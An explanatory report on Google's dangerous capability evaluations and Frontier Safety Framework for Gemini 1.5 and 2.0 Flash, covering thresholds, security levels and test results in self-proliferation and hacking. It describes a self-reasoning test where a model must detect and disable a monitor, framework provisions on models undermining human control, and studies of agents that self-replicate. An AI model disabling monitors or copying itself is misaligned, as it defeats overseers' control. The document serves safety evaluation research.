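# Google's dangerous capability reporting for Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2024 to 2025

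## The models, the documents and the dates

Gemini is a family of AI models that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has released since December 2023. They are large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text, images and other data and then write replies to users' input. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published the Frontier Safety Framework (the Framework), its protocol for detecting and responding to severe risks from its models, such as the ability to hack computer systems or help someone make a weapon. That month Google also expanded its technical report on Gemini 1.5, and the longer version included results from tests for such abilities.

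In December 2024 Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a newer and mostly stronger model, without a model card. A model card is a short document that normally comes with a new model and describes its design, limits and test results. Google published the card in April 2025. By then critics outside the company were asking what Google had tested for and how outsiders could check.

### The three models

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024 in a post titled *Our next-generation model*. They described it as a mid-size model that performed about as well as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, then Google's largest, while using less computing power. Its main new feature was that it could take in up to 1 million tokens (words, or pieces of words, images or sound) at once, compared with 32,000 for Gemini 1.0. At first only a limited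 group of developers and business customers could try it.

Gemini 1.5 Flash came three months later. Hassabis (2024) presented it in *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents* as a lighter and cheaper model for high-volume work. Google made it by distillation from 1.5 Pro, which means training the smaller model to reproduce the larger one's most important knowledge and skills.

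Gemini 2.0 Flash was more capable than 1.5 Pro, although its name suggests another of the smaller models. At launch, Google said in Pichai's *Introducing Gemini 2.0* that it beat 1.5 Pro on key benchmarks at twice the speed. The scores in Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) mostly support this. 2.0 Flash scored 90.9% on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, against 86.5% for 1.5 Pro, and 63.5% against 52.0% on a set of competition problems that Google keeps off the web. It scored clearly lower on a test of long documents (70.5% against 82.6%) and slightly lower on audio and video.

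2.0 Flash could also call tools natively, such as Google Search or a program that runs code. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a later technical report, lists tool use as unsupported in both 1.5 models. This difference matters for danger testing because many of the relevant tests have a model act as an agent, doing a job on a computer over many steps. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec 2024)*, a page from a research group that tracks the abilities of AI models, ranks 2.0 Flash second of 94 models at its release, so the missing card concerned a model near the front of the field. It now ranks 147th of 253.

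### Capability tests and content tests

Google and other developers use the word "safety" for two sorts of testing that have little in common.

A content-policy test checks whether a model produces material that its developer prohibits. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) lists child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content such as encouragement of suicide, harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in his commentary *The Gemini 1.5 Report*, found nearly the same list in Google's updated 1.5 report, plus a rule against revealing personal information. Testers send the model prompts, and a person or an automatic classifier counts the replies that break the policy. The score is the violation rate, so refusing a forbidden request counts as a pass.

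A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. Testers give the model a job, such as breaking into a computer system or persuading a person to click on a link, and record how far it gets. Because a model may refuse a job it is able to do, testers look for ways around refusals. Mary Phuong, one of the researchers behind Google DeepMind's tests, described evaluations in *Dangerous Capability Evals* (2024) as work that technical researchers can do to help policy and governance go well.

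Another of those researchers explained the name in a comment under Mowshowitz's *AI 57 All the AI news that's fit to print* (2024). The team avoided the term "safety evaluations" because the tests measure what a model can do, much as ordinary benchmarks do. But developers use benchmarks to improve their models, so they usually want current models to score above zero. A dangerous capability evaluation gauges whether some type of harm is plausible, so it can be a good test even if every current model fails it.

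Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and this training can get in the way of capability testing. One reader in the same comment thread worried that it might teach a model to stop talking about an ability it still has, and wanted Google DeepMind to also evaluate base models, which have not yet had this training. The researcher thought base models would do much worse on the tests, and put the chance that the base version of the tested model would beat the tuned one at less than one in a million, barring a basic error in the reasoning. But the researcher also granted that models sometimes drop a subject without openly refusing, and that this could be close to certain depending on the definition. How much a low score shows about a model's ability therefore depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and tuning that testers use to bring out that ability in full. The researcher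 named better elicitation as a priority for the team's later work.

The two kinds of results can also give different impressions of a model's safety. In automated tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash's text replies broke content policy more often than 2.0 Flash's had, by 8.7 percentage points. Google reviewed the flagged replies manually and found that most were false alarms or minor. In a separate section of the same card, Google judged the model unlikely to reach any of the Framework's danger thresholds, based on tests of the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. A reader who saw only the content figures would think the model had become less safe, but those figures don't measure whether it could help with a cyberattack.

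Google's labels give little indication of what was tested. It uses "assurance evaluations" for tests that staff outside a model's development team run to inform release decisions. In the 1.5 report, as Mowshowitz describes it, these included tests for hacking, persuasion and weapons knowledge. The assurance results in the 2.0 Flash card concern content policy.

### The earlier tests on Gemini 1.0

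The 1.5 tests grew out of a set that Google DeepMind ran on Gemini 1.0 in January 2024, the month after that model's release. They covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (a model's ability to acquire resources and run copies of itself without human help) and self-reasoning, which included tasks where a model had to modify itself. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks were still in development. The team found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs. Oddly, the smaller Gemini Pro was often more persuasive than the larger Ultra. The researcher who commented under *AI 57* attributed much of this to factors other than ability, since repeating a request made people more likely to click on a link. Pro also scored higher on four of nine self-proliferation tasks, but neither model came close to completing those four,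 and the researcher thought the gaps were probably smaller than the noise. The team also worked on ways to measure how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, and hired eight forecasters to predict when models would reach certain scores. Google cited this work when it tested 1.5 Pro, and by then it had CBRN questions to add.

### Reports, cards and frameworks

Google likens its technical reports to academic papers and says they describe a model's capabilities, limitations and benchmark results. The Gemini 1.5 report had reached 153 pages by May 2024, according to *Google Gemini 1.5 and Flash LLMs Show Significant Advances Hidden in Research*, a Synthedia newsletter article on the update. Google included its dangerous capability results for Gemini 1.5 in the report, among much material on translation, video and mathematics.

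A model card is far shorter; the one for 2.0 Flash has six pages. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews" of a model's design and evaluation. A typical Google card has a few lines on the model's inputs, outputs and training data, a table of benchmark scores, notes on intended uses and known limits, and a summary of safety testing. Google's cards were not meant to hold all the evidence, since Google told readers in the 2.0 Flash card to also expect a technical report once per model family and further reports on dangerous capability evaluations "at regular cadences".

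A safety framework is a company policy that is not specific to any one model. According to the second version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), such a framework should identify the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without extra safeguards, provide for detecting when a model reaches them, and prepare plans in advance for when one does. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called Google DeepMind's thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and promised "early warning evaluations" to alert the company as a model approaches one.

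The Framework contains thresholds but no test scores. To judge whether Gemini 1.5 Pro was safely below a CCL, a reader has to take the threshold from the Framework and the score from the technical report, then work out whether the test measures what the threshold describes. Most of the argument over Google's reporting is about that last step or about scores that Google had not published.

Google has since changed how it divides results between documents. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page now directs readers to separate safety reports for full results and to model cards for summaries. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for instance, has sections on elicitation, CBRN risks, cybersecurity and independent external testing.

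### Timeline

At launch, Google promised that 2.0 Flash would leave its experimental stage in January 2025. "Experimental" is Google's label for a model that the public can use before the company declares it generally available. From the first day, Gemini users around the world could select the model on the web, on a computer or a phone, and Google said the mobile app would have it soon. Google removed the label in the app on 30 January, as Android Authority's *Gemini 2.0 Flash is finally ready for prime time* (2025) reported. The formal date of general availability is 5 February, when Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.0*, declared the model generally available to developers. Google (2025) confirmed in a companion post that app users had received the updated model the week before.

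That was one day after version 2.0 of the Framework came out. Google DeepMind said in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that it had already used the Framework in evaluating Gemini 2.0, but the post has no scores.

Two model cards narrow down when Google published the Gemini 2.5 technical report. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, still described the report as forthcoming. By 26 June, the 2.5 Flash card linked to it.

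| Date | Event | Source for the date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | Google announces Gemini 1.5 Pro and opens a limited preview | Pichai and Hassabis |
| 14 May 2024 | Google introduces Gemini 1.5 Flash and links to an updated 1.5 technical report | Hassabis |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes version 1.0 of the Framework | Dragan and colleagues |
| 11 December 2024 | Google releases Gemini 2.0 Flash as an experimental model | Epoch AI |
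| 30 January 2025 | Google drops the "experimental" label in the Gemini app | Android Authority |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind publishes version 2.0 of the Framework | Google DeepMind |
| 5 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash becomes generally available | Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick |
| 15 April 2025 | Google publishes the Gemini 2.0 Flash model card | Google |
| Between 9 May and 26 June 2025 | Google publishes the Gemini 2.5 technical report | Google, Google |

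The 2.0 Flash card thus appeared 125 days after the public could first use the model, and 69 days after general availability.

One date that critics use does not fit this table. In April 2025 Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told TechCrunch that Google had last published dangerous capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Dataconomy's *Los expertos dicen que el informe de seguridad de Gemini 2.5* (2025) and All Global News' *Google AI Model Report* both report the remark. The model must be Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Mowshowitz was already discussing its dangerous capability results in May 2024.

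The confusion probably comes from how Google updates its reports. Synthedia complained that the company adds material to the copies on its own server without marking a new version. In May 2024 the 153-page text was on that server, while a public archive of research papers still had a 77-page version dated 25 April. Woodside may have been using a later copy of the long text, perhaps the one that replaced the short version in the archive. Because Google did not mark its edits, it is hard for outsiders to determine exactly when it added the capability results, but May fits the evidence better than June. The difference matters little to Woodside's complaint, since counting from either month, Google had gone at least ten months without publishing a new set of results.

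## How the first Frontier Safety Framework was meant to work

Version 1.0 of the Framework is seven pages long. Google published it three days after linking to the expanded Gemini 1.5 report, so the company had already tested Gemini 1.5 Pro when the thresholds became public.

### From paths to harm to thresholds

Google's researchers picked domains where future models seemed most likely to pose severe risks and identified the main ways a model could cause harm in each. They then defined each Critical Capability Level (CCL) as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm.

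Google reasoned that many known biological threats are out of reach for non-experts because non-experts don't know how much harm the agents could do, or how to acquire and use them. A model could fill those gaps by suggesting plausible attack strategies or giving detailed instructions. Google therefore set a threshold for biological weapons at the point where a model could give a non-expert enough help to cause harm.

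The same method, applied to four domains, produced seven CCLs.

| Domain | CCL | What a model at this level could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | Autonomy level 1 | Acquire resources on its own and use them to run and maintain more copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity | Bio amateur enablement level 1 | Significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, beyond what other means would allow |
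| Biosecurity | Bio expert enablement level 1 | Significantly help someone with a PhD or more develop a new biological threat that could cause a very serious incident |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy level 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement level 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as ones that disrupt critical national infrastructure |
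| Machine learning R&D | Machine learning R&D level 1 | Significantly speed up research at a leading AI laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
| Machine learning R&D | Machine learning R&D level 2 | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

The autonomy threshold is close to what Google DeepMind's testers had called self-proliferation in their work on Gemini 1.0. Google treated it as a misuse risk because, if a bad actor set such a model to work, a shortage of money or computers would no longer limit how much it could do. The reasoning for machine learning R&D is less direct. If a company mismanaged a model at those levels, malicious actors could use it to speed up their own AI development, and the models they built might then have the abilities in the other rows.

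Only one of the seven definitions contains a number, a tripling that Google offered as an example. The rest use words such as "significantly" and "severe", so somebody has to judge whether a test result meets the threshold. Google also counted abilities that people could foreseeably add to a model through fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). A test of the model as Google ships it could therefore miss abilities that count towards a CCL. Google listed better elicitation among the things it still had to work on.

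In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Mowshowitz was struck by how high the thresholds were. He called autonomy level 1 "a five alarm fire" and compared it to the level at which OpenAI must stop training under its own framework. He equated machine learning R&D level 2 with the singularity, meaning runaway AI progress. A high threshold is not necessarily a flaw, because its exact height matters less if the warning comes well below it and the protections are ready by then.

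He also found it strange that persuasion was missing from the Framework, since Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for it. A commenter on his post replied that AI research, autonomy and hacking were much more likely to lead to extreme harm, at least for the next few years. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons were missing too. Google said that its existing tests covered them and that it might add them later.

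### Testing early enough

For each CCL, Google planned a set of early warning evaluations that a model should be able to pass well before it reaches the CCL. Passing is a warning that the model may reach the CCL before the next round of tests.

Google aimed to run the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute combines the size of the model, the amount of training data, the computation and improvements in algorithms into one number. For example, a new method that gets the same performance from half the computation doubles effective compute. Google roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. If developers enlarge the model and its training data in step, computation grows with the square of the model's size, so a sixfold increase would mean a model about 2.45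 times as large, near the top of that range. Fine-tuning needs its own schedule because it can improve a model a good deal while adding little computation.

A footnote gives the size of the safety buffer. Google had to be confident that a model would pass the tests before it came within a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the CCL.

Suppose a model will reach some CCL at 60 units of effective compute. The tests have to be easy enough for any model with 10 units to pass, since 10 is a sixth of 60. A model with 11 units passes, and its effective compute can still grow about 5.5 times before it reaches the CCL. A model with 9 units fails, and the next test is not due until 54 units. It passes that test, but its effective compute can then grow by only 6 units, or about 11%, before it reaches the CCL.

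This holds for any numbers. If a model with effective compute *C* fails the tests, the CCL must lie above 6*C*, so the next round of tests always comes before a model reaches the CCL. The rule guarantees a warning, but the warning could come anywhere from nearly a factor of six in effective compute before the CCL to just before it. If a company's effective compute grew tenfold a year, a factor of six would give about nine months' notice, and the 11% margin a little over two weeks. Google could get more notice by making the tests easier or running them more often.

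Even the basic guarantee holds only if Google tests on time and knows roughly where the CCL lies. No model had reached a CCL when Google wrote the framework, so Google had to predict where it would lie, assuming that abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute. Mowshowitz objected that Google relies more on that assumption the longer it waits between tests. He thought Google's sixfold interval was "at best pushing it". By his account, Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase and OpenAI at every doubling, though he doubted that OpenAI would keep to its schedule. Over a hundredfold increase, Google would test twice, Anthropic three times and OpenAI six times.

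Some of the testing was still only planned. Dragan and colleagues said that the work on Gemini 1.0 explored mechanisms that could later form an early warning system. *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* (Albergotti, 2024), published by the news site Semafor on launch day, described the document as "light on technical details" about how Google would run the evaluations. Albergotti concluded that nobody really knew yet whether the technology was good enough for the Framework to succeed.

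### Responding to a warning

Google said that once a model passed a set of early warning evaluations, it would draw up a response plan based on an analysis of the CCL and the test results. It would also consider where it meant to deploy the model and any other risks the review had found. Dragan and colleagues added that the plan should consider the overall balance of benefits and risks.

The plan uses two kinds of protection. Security measures keep people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Someone who steals the weights may be able to remove the safeguards and use every ability the model has. Deployment measures limit what people can get out of a model while Google runs it for them. Google defined five levels of security measures and four levels of deployment measures.

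| Level | Security of the weights | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Standard industry practice, such as multi-factor login and basic access controls | Safety fine-tuning and filters against general misuse |
| 1 | Limited access to the raw weights of the most valuable models, and separation of models in development from models in use | The full range of industry safeguards against the specific dangerous ability, with periodic attempts to break them |
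| 2 | No access for anyone outside the core research team acting alone, with exceptions for business need | A target for how well the safeguards must work, and no deployment until testing shows that they meet it |
| 3 | Access only through hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging | High confidence that nobody can get at the ability at all |
| 4 | In general no human access to the weights, even for people acting together, plus specialised hardware | (none) |

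The security and deployment levels are numbered separately from the CCLs, so a model at autonomy level 1 does not necessarily need security level 1. Google could not yet provide everything in the table. It described the technical options for deployment level 3 as an open research problem.

Mowshowitz went through the table with Gemini 1.5 Pro in mind. He would have accepted security level 2 for the time being and thought deployment level 1 was probably good enough. He called security level 0 "utterly bonkers", although he believed the major laboratories were at that level.

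If a model passed the tests before Google had the right protections ready, Google wrote that it would pause further deployment or development, or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise early warning evaluations. Both responses were meant to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security and that Google deployed no model at a CCL without appropriate deployment measures. Security had to come first, during development, because someone could steal a model's weights before any customer had used it.

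Mowshowitz read this passage as a promise to halt until the protections were in place. That is a fair reading of its purpose, but Google could also respond to a warning by building a more precise test and continuing if the model did not pass it. This can be reasonable, because an early warning evaluation is designed to go off some way below the CCL. But it leaves a lot to Google's judgement when it would have the most to lose by stopping.

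### What the first version left open

Google defined seven dangerous abilities and nine levels of protection but didn't say which level each ability required, listing that as future work. Readers therefore couldn't tell what Google would do, beyond writing a plan, if a Gemini model passed, say, the hacking tests. Mowshowitz compared this part to an empty box labeled "mitigation plan here".

Google also said that each set of evaluations would have a specific pass condition for its alert threshold, but it published none of these conditions, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a test score should have triggered an alert. It gave no figure for any model's effective compute either, so outsiders couldn't tell when a test was due.

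The Framework did not commit Google to publishing test results, either for Gemini 1.5 or for Gemini 2.0 Flash seven months later. It said only that Google was exploring internal policies on alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" when, for example, a model passed the tests. Any duty to publish has to come from elsewhere, such as the commitments that Google and other companies made at the AI summit in Seoul the week after the Framework came out.

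Google scheduled the tests by effective compute and fine-tuning time, not by release, so it could release a model between two rounds of testing and still follow the schedule. The schedule was not yet in force when Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024, as Google aimed to implement the Framework by early 2025.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who had reviewed the frameworks of several AI companies, pointed out that the word "commit" does not appear in the document. Google instead described what it was "aiming" to do. Mowshowitz, who relayed this point, was more positive at first. He argued that any framework is far better than none, because outsiders can only criticise and improve a plan they can read. He thought the basic design was the same as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and he credited Google DeepMind with covering all of Google, whereas OpenAI's framework did not bind Microsoft, which had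 access to OpenAI's models. But by the end he agreed with Stein-Perlman that the document was "weak and unambitious", and said it had disappointed him.

Dragan and colleagues at Google DeepMind called the Framework exploratory, expected it to change significantly, and said that the risks it addressed were "beyond the reach of present-day models". The results for Gemini 1.0, in which Google's testers had found no strong dangerous capabilities, gave that claim some support. If it was right, Google had time to add the missing details. But the Framework is meant to detect when models begin to pose those risks, and for that purpose the missing pass marks are a more serious problem than the cautious wording, because even a firm promise to respond means little to outsiders who don't know which results would trigger a response.

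### What later versions changed

Google has revised the Framework three times, releasing version 2.0 in February 2025, version 3.0 in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026. Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Google appears to have been using it the following month too, since its report on Gemini 4 Argon includes assessments against a kind of threshold introduced in version 3.1.

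In version 2.0, Google supplied much of the missing mapping between CCLs and protections. It dropped its own five security levels and recommended a level for each misuse CCL on a 1-to-5 scale from RAND, an American research institute. It recommended level 2 for models at the weapons and hacking thresholds, and levels 3 and 4 for models at the two machine learning R&D thresholds.

This was more specific but not obviously stricter. In version 1.0, Google had treated its own level 1, the first step above standard practice, as roughly equal to RAND level 3. Google reasoned that the amateurs who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal a model, and that cyber defences may improve along with attacks. In version 3.1, Google raised the recommendation for weapons, hacking and manipulation to a new "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced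 non-state groups.

For deployment, Google replaced the four levels with a single process based on the old level 2. Staff build safeguards and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate body must then approve the safety case. Version 2.0 required this approval before general availability, so Google could apparently release an experimental model to the public without it. Version 3.0 extended the requirement to external deployments in general and, for models at a machine learning R&D threshold, to large-scale use inside the company.

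**Risks covered.** In version 2.0, Google widened biosecurity to all CBRN weapons but dropped the separate threshold for helping experts. It also removed the autonomy domain, reasoning that a new section on models that deliberately undermine human control covered most of the danger. In version 3.0, Google brought persuasion back as "harmful manipulation", 16 months after leaving it out of version 1.0. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) described the new threshold as covering models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings.

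Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, which sit below the CCLs and are meant to catch "significant but not severe" harm. There are two so far, one for CBRN weapons and one for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out their undermining human control. An alert threshold only signals that a CCL may be near, whereas a model that reaches a tracked level is already a cause for concern, and Google assesses and reduces the risk in proportion. A researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, welcomed the change in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) but noted that Google does not explain what separates significant harm from severe harm in practice.

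The CCL definitions have become harder for outsiders to compare with test scores. In version 2.0, Google gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example for machine learning R&D, and set one of the hacking thresholds at a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack. Version 3.0 dropped both figures, and that hacking threshold now refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Flynn and colleagues said they had sharpened the definitions to pick out the most critical threats, which may help Google decide where to concentrate its efforts.

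Only the first version of the framework used the sixfold and three-month intervals. In version 2.0, Google said it would evaluate its most powerful models "regularly". Version 3.0 tied the assessments to releases, so Google now assesses each new frontier model for its first external deployment, and later versions if they have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better. This closes a gap that could have let an untested new model reach the public, though version 3.1 exempts low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

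The buffer no longer has a stated size. In the glossary to version 3.1, Google says only that it sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the CCLs, and no version of the Framework gives a pass mark for any test. Under version 3.1, Google can also move an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if Google judges that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but outsiders could not tell from the Framework that it had happened.

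Google weakened the framework's wording on pauses in later versions. In version 1.0, Google said it "would" put work on hold or add further protocols. In version 2.0, the response plan "may involve" a hold, and Google said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Since version 3.0, the framework has listed conditions under which Google will accept a risk. Google considers, for example, whether other companies' public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, because its own release would then add little danger. This reasoning is sound for any one release, but if every company follows it, the least careful company will set the standard for all of them.

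Version 2.0 of the framework was the first with a section on disclosure. If Google finds that a model has reached a CCL and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities where that will help make AI safe. The information may include test results and plans for reducing the risk. Google may also consider telling other outside organisations. If Google judges a model to be below every CCL, the section does not call for any disclosure. It does not list the public as a recipient. Google kept these terms nearly word for word in versions 3.0 and 3.1.

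The GovAI researcher still found outside accountability limited in version 3.1. Google says it may involve external parties, but it does not say when, in what role or with what information, or who inside the company can block a release. Google has nonetheless begun to publish more than the Framework requires. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) is a separate document about how one model fares under the Framework. Google had not produced such a document for Gemini 1.5 Pro or Gemini 2.0 Flash when it released them.

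## What the tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro found

Google's own staff tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in five areas: self-proliferation, offensive cybersecurity, finding vulnerabilities in code, CBRN knowledge and persuasion. They tested only text, although the model could also take in images, audio and video. Self-reasoning, which Google DeepMind had tested on Gemini 1.0, is not on the list that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Gemini 1.5 Report*. In July 2024, Phuong still counted it among the team's four main categories of tests. Self-reasoning tests check whether a model can work out facts about itself and the guardrails around it. In Phuong's example, a model has to write an angry email containing a swear word while a monitor blocks swear words, so it must realise that the monitor exists and disable it.

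In June 2024, Google republished many of the scores in *Gemma 2*, a technical report on a family of smaller models that anyone can download. The report lists the new model's results beside those of Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so readers can compare the two Gemini models test by test.

### Self-proliferation

Google gave the model ten tasks that an AI system might have to do to keep itself running and cover its costs. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a page in a public library of AI tests, lists them. Four tasks require the model to set up an email account, a Bitcoin wallet, a language model or a web agent. In others it has to track an employee, build a product that people would pay for, or edit a podcast so that a celebrity seems to ask for donations on its behalf. The rest are machine learning tasks, such as distilling a model or implementing a research paper.

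A model that fails all ten tasks scores zero, even if it nearly completed some of them. Google therefore split each task into milestones, sub-steps that the model has to pass in order. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure that Google DeepMind used on Gemini 1.0. For each milestone, testers set up the task as if the agent had already completed the earlier steps, then ran the agent ten times.

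Gemini 1.5 Pro completed none of the ten tasks from start to finish, not even installing a Bitcoin wallet, which Google considered the easiest. But it passed 25 of the 45 milestones, or 56%, while Gemini 1.0 Ultra had passed 16, or 36%. 1.5 Pro passed every milestone in two tasks, and Ultra had done so in one.

Google also measured, in bits, how much help the model would have needed to finish all the tasks. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. When a model had failed a milestone in all ten unguided runs, an expert could step in and choose the best of several actions that the model proposed. Choosing one of eight counts as three bits. If none of the proposals would do, testers could write the solution themselves and look up how likely the model had been to produce it. A step to which the model gave a 1 in 1,024 chance would count as ten bits. In total,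 1.5 Pro needed 11,046 bits of help, about 15% less than Ultra's 13,026. This was a much smaller improvement than the one in the milestone count, and 1.5 Pro still needed an average of about 1,100 bits per task. Phuong hoped that such a measure would fall fairly smoothly from model to model, so that Google could extend the trend and estimate when a model would pass.

An agent can pass 56% of milestones and still complete no tasks. Suppose a task has five milestones, close to the average of 4.5 in Google's set, and the agent has a 56% chance of passing each one regardless of how it did on the others. Its chance of passing all five is 0.56⁵, or about 5.5%. If it tried ten such tasks once each, it would have a 57% chance of failing all of them. With 50 attempts at a single task, it would have a 94% chance of completing it at least once. Mowshowitz had something like this in mind when he wrote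 that "in theory with enough attempts it could get interesting".

The 5.5% is probably far too high, though, because the 56% is the share of milestones passed, not the success rate per run. Google appears to have counted a milestone as passed if the model managed it in at least one run. A model with only an 8% chance of passing each milestone on any one run would still pass about 57% of them at least once if it had ten runs at each. But it would complete a task with five such milestones only about three times in a million attempts.

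The milestones were also not equally hard. If a model always passes four of a task's five milestones and never passes the fifth, its average success rate is 80%, but it will never finish the task. This was probably closer to the real situation, because eight of the ten tasks had at least one milestone that 1.5 Pro did not pass.

Both calculations also assume that the milestones are independent, so that success at one has no bearing on success at the next. This is unrealistic for several reasons, which don't all bias the estimate in the same direction. An agent's skill with a web browser, for example, affects its chance of passing every milestone that needs one. In the extreme case, one hidden factor decides the outcome of every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use this case to show how far off an estimate can be when it is made by multiplying the milestones' success rates. If the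 factor is favourable 56% of the time, the agent finishes 56% of its runs, however many milestones there are.

The prepared states can make a model look better than it is. In a real run, the agent has to reach each milestone itself and then deal with any problems it has created along the way. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of AI agents on long security tasks, gives an example from a later Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model seemed poor at reusing what it had gained earlier in a task, mostly because it had never reached the point where it had anything to reuse. A milestone test would have started it at that point.

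However, an agent may bypass a milestone. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) records a case where one type of web vulnerability let agents run commands directly on the target machine. They could then take full control without the remote login that counted as an earlier milestone, and more runs reached the later milestone than the earlier one. Multiplying the scores for separate milestones would miss those runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Højmark and others, which found that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

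The self-replication study uses a method that is sounder when agents take the steps in order. It follows complete runs and calculates, for each milestone, the share of runs reaching the previous milestone that also passed this one. Multiplying these shares gives the true completion rate without assuming that the steps are independent. The drawback is that weak agents, for which Google DeepMind had designed its milestones, rarely get far enough to be measured on the later steps.

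An agent that gets repeated attempts at a task is much more likely to finish it if somebody saves its work after each successful step than if it starts over after each failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues worked out both cases for the paper-implementation task, where both Gemini 1.0 models had failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. If the agent has to start over whenever it fails, then under the assumptions of their model, those forty failures are enough to say with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts at single milestones, or 185 by a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same forty failures support that statement for only ten attempts.

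Gemini 1.5 Pro had become better at parts of these jobs but still could not do a whole one. That result is now old, and the title of the self-replication study indicates that by May 2026 researchers had found language models that could hack into machines and copy themselves without human help.

### Offensive cybersecurity

The hacking tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve secret information. Phuong noted that people design such puzzles mainly for entertainment and training. Google used three sets of them.

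| Set of challenges | Solved by Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Solved by Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InterCode-CTF, a public set | 28 of 76 (37%) | 62 of 76 (82%) |
| Google DeepMind's in-house set | 3 of 13 (23%) | 4 of 13 (31%) |
| Set based on Hack The Box, a site for practising hacking | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

The increase on InterCode-CTF is the largest change in any of the tests. For security reasons, Google left out the challenges that need internet access, so its percentages can be compared between the two Gemini models but not with other developers' scores on the same set.

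Inspect Evals describes the in-house challenges on a second page also titled *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*. The challenges cover weaknesses in web applications, ready-made exploits, databases, gaining extra privileges on a Linux machine, and cracking or guessing passwords. In four of them, Google directed the model to short word lists for guessing passwords. In the original tests on Gemini 1.0, each model had ten attempts at a challenge, and Google counted it as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. This rule suits a test of dangerous abilities because a real attacker can often try again, but the model may usually fail a challenge that is counted as solved.

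One extra success out of 13 is too small a difference to show progress on the in-house set. The scores suggest that 1.5 Pro had become much better at easy puzzles and hardly better at difficult ones. The tests also had a weakness. The model had only 14 challenges left to solve on InterCode-CTF and had solved none in the hardest set, so Google could have seen moderate progress mainly on the 13 in-house challenges. Phuong said in July that the suite had plenty of easy challenges and some slightly harder ones, but lacked very difficult ones.

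Mowshowitz reported that Google had found nothing worrisome in this area. The model's score of zero out of 13 on whole attacks against realistic targets supports that conclusion. But the conclusion leaves out that the model more than doubled its predecessor's score on the largest set.

### Finding vulnerabilities in code

A model that can spot security flaws in software can help people fix them or exploit them. Google tested this ability with multiple-choice questions about pieces of code. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 60% right on a set called PrimeVul and 51% on a paired version of it. On the three sets where Google also reported Ultra's score, 1.5 Pro did better on one (58% against 54%) and worse on two (56% against 59%, and 67% against 74%).

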